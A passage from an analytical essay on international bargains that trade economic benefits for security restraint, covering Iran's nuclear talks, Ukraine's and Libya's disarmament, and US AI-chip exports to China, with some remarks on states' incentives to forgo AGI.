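Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers limited its uranium enrichment, which produces fuel for reactors and, taken further, material for bombs. In return, Iran could sell oil freely again and use about $50 billion of its frozen money, equal to an eighth of its annual national income. Its economy grew by about 13% the following year, mostly because of oil. The deal offered no protection against attack. Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran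 began to exceed the limits a year later.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again on 28 February 2026. By June 2026 the United States and Iran were discussing a new exchange. A draft memorandum would require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would suspend sanctions without permanently ending them (Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). Iranian media said 60 days of talks on nuclear issues and a full end to sanctions would follow, according to AFP's *Iran Media Says US Draft Deal Includes 60-Day Nuclear Talks* (2026).

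The dispute was about timing as well as money. Ynet's *Trump faces political risk as Iran insists on immediate cash release* (2026) reports that Iran wanted $12 billion of its roughly $100 billion in frozen assets immediately, and that Washington rejected any payment in advance. Mohsen Rezaei, then an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, called the release of $24 billion a "test of trust" (CNA's *Iran says frozen funds key to progress in US talks* (2026)). These sums were about 3% and 7% of Iran's prewar national income of roughly $350 billion. Because the money was Iran's own, an offer to return it looks to Iranians like the repayment of a debt, though it looks to Americans like a payment.

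By November both governments had hardened their positions. Iran sent a new nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven conditions, including ending sanctions and paying war reparations. The United States wanted nuclear issues included in any first round of talks (Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026)). Each government wanted the other to make the first concession. Ukraine and Russia solved this problem by exchanging warheads and fuel at the same time.

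Iran also told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" because inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from June 2025, and it no longer knows where the material is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

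Iran may still accept limits on its nuclear program if it is offered enough in return. The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks* quotes a senior Middle Eastern official as saying that Iran had been close to a nuclear compromise earlier in 2026. But the 2015 deal offered only money, and Iran has since lost much of that money and been attacked twice. It is unlikely to accept a similar deal now unless the deal also makes another attack less likely.

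### Economy first or arms first

Brooks uses historical cases to show how differently states can choose between wealth and military safety. North Korea after the Second World War and the Soviet Union until the mid-1980s put arms well ahead of their economies. Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s accepted more military danger to strengthen their economies.

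At different times, the Soviet Union refused and accepted restraint in exchange for security. Its military rivals were much the same in 1988 as in 1983, but it had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and a failing economy. What a state wants in exchange for restraint could change just as quickly, so an offer that one government refused might be worth repeating to the next.

Ukraine is the most important case in Brooks's argument. In 1993 John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, predicted that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever the West did, because it needed them against Russia. The political scientist Steven Miller replied that keeping them would cost Ukraine too much in maintenance and in lost aid and trade. Ukraine gave them up, as Miller had predicted. Brooks concludes that a theory in which states always put security before wealth cannot explain that decision.

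That conclusion is a little too strong, since Ukraine did not fully control the weapons and keeping them might have provoked Russia. Economic strength also pays for later armies, as Brooks accepts, so a government can put its economy first without caring less about safety. British officials in the 1930s called the economy a "fourth arm of defence" because they expected to need it in a long war.

With nuclear weapons, wealth and security usually conflict. AGI might increase both, so a government that would have given up nuclear weapons, as Ukraine did, might insist on keeping AGI.

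### What later governments learned

The Budapest Memorandum did not protect Ukraine when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 or launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Just Security cites these breaches to explain why Ukrainians are reluctant to make peace without an "ironclad security mechanism". Carnegie describes Ukraine's demand for "guarantees" as a response to the failure of the memorandum's "assurances". In 2023 Bill Clinton said he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, because he thought Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had kept them.

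Others still defend the bargain. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* called it a "win-win-win outcome" that met Ukraine's main demands and spared it the isolation of North Korea and Iran. That assessment was made for the twentieth anniversary of the January 1994 statement, weeks before Russia seized Crimea, so it leaves out the worst consequence. The point about isolation still has some merit. By SIPRI's figures, foreign grants and loans to Ukraine's government in 2025 were more than twenty times the value of the 1994 package, and Ukraine's partners might have been much less generous if it had defied them to keep nuclear weapons.

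We can't know whether a nuclear Ukraine would have been safer. It would have needed years to gain full control of the weapons and replace the ageing missiles, and Russia might have attacked during that time. Either way, governments deciding whether to disarm can see that Ukraine gave up its weapons permanently and that one of the states that had promised to respect its borders later invaded. IAI's *Securing Ukraine after the War* (2026) adds that Russia's nuclear threats did much to shape the Western response, which suggests that a protector may hesitate when the attacker has nuclear weapons.

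Libya's experience had a more direct effect on at least one government, North Korea's. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had used promises of security to persuade Libya to disarm and had then attacked it. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its government reacted angrily.

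The opposing view is that Libya's programme was too primitive to save Gaddafi. The revolt began at home, and a bomb would have been of little use against his own citizens, though it might have kept NATO out. Western governments had also promised only to deal with him as a normal ruler, not to support him against a rebellion. That distinction is reasonable in law, but it would do little to reassure another dictator who cares mainly about his regime's survival, because a promise that covers only the country's borders leaves out the main danger, an uprising.

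North Korea had tested two bombs before Gaddafi fell, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them, though it may have given North Korea's leaders a convenient argument for a decision they had already made. Libya's fate probably does make states less willing to trust new offers, and that distrust can be expensive. In the earlier example with two goods, a security guarantee that raised a state's chance of survival from 85% to 95% cut its price for forgoing AGI to one national income a year. If the state thinks others are only 50% likely to honour the guarantee, its chance of survival is 90% and its price rises to 6.2 national incomes a year.

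### American chips for China

The dispute between the United States and China over AI chips also involves a trade between money and security, although neither country is giving up AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China because they could strengthen China's armed forces and AI companies. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell China a weakened chip, the H20, if the US government received 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 he extended the arrangement to the much more powerful H200 and raised the government's share to 25%.

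The administration at one point asked for half of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told a closed congressional hearing that he had proposed 15% and eventually accepted 25%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The Commerce Department has since licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese companies. If Nvidia sold them all at about $30,000 each, the government's 25% share would be $4.4 billion, or roughly 0.014% of American national income.

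That sum does not measure how much the administration valued American security, because it had other reasons for the sales. Trump said they would support American jobs and manufacturing, and officials argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Some officials may have believed that the sales would make the United States safer in the long run. Nvidia also had an interest in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Still, the administration was willing to let a rival have a useful part of what it needs for advanced AI in return for fairly ordinary commercial benefits. Either the administration thought the danger was small,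 or it did not think security must always come first in the AI race.

China has been reluctant to buy Nvidia's AI chips. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from ordering the chip. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The next month China let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, approving each import separately. Each company is thought to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips must stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). James links the limits to China's wish to make its own chips.

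China is accepting slower progress in AI now so that the United States cannot cut off its supply later. In Brooks's terms, it is giving up some present strength for greater strength and independence in future. China may therefore put a low value on any benefit that a rival controls, which would make access to American AI systems or chips less useful as compensation. China may also have less principled motives, such as protecting its own chipmakers from competition or holding out for a better chip than the H200.

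The import figures also overstate China's sacrifice, because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to close this route with a rule, effective in February 2027, that requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)). If China then lets in many more H200s, its earlier limits were probably easy to bear because its companies could rent chips abroad. If it keeps them out, we will have better evidence that it is willing to make a substantial sacrifice for independence.
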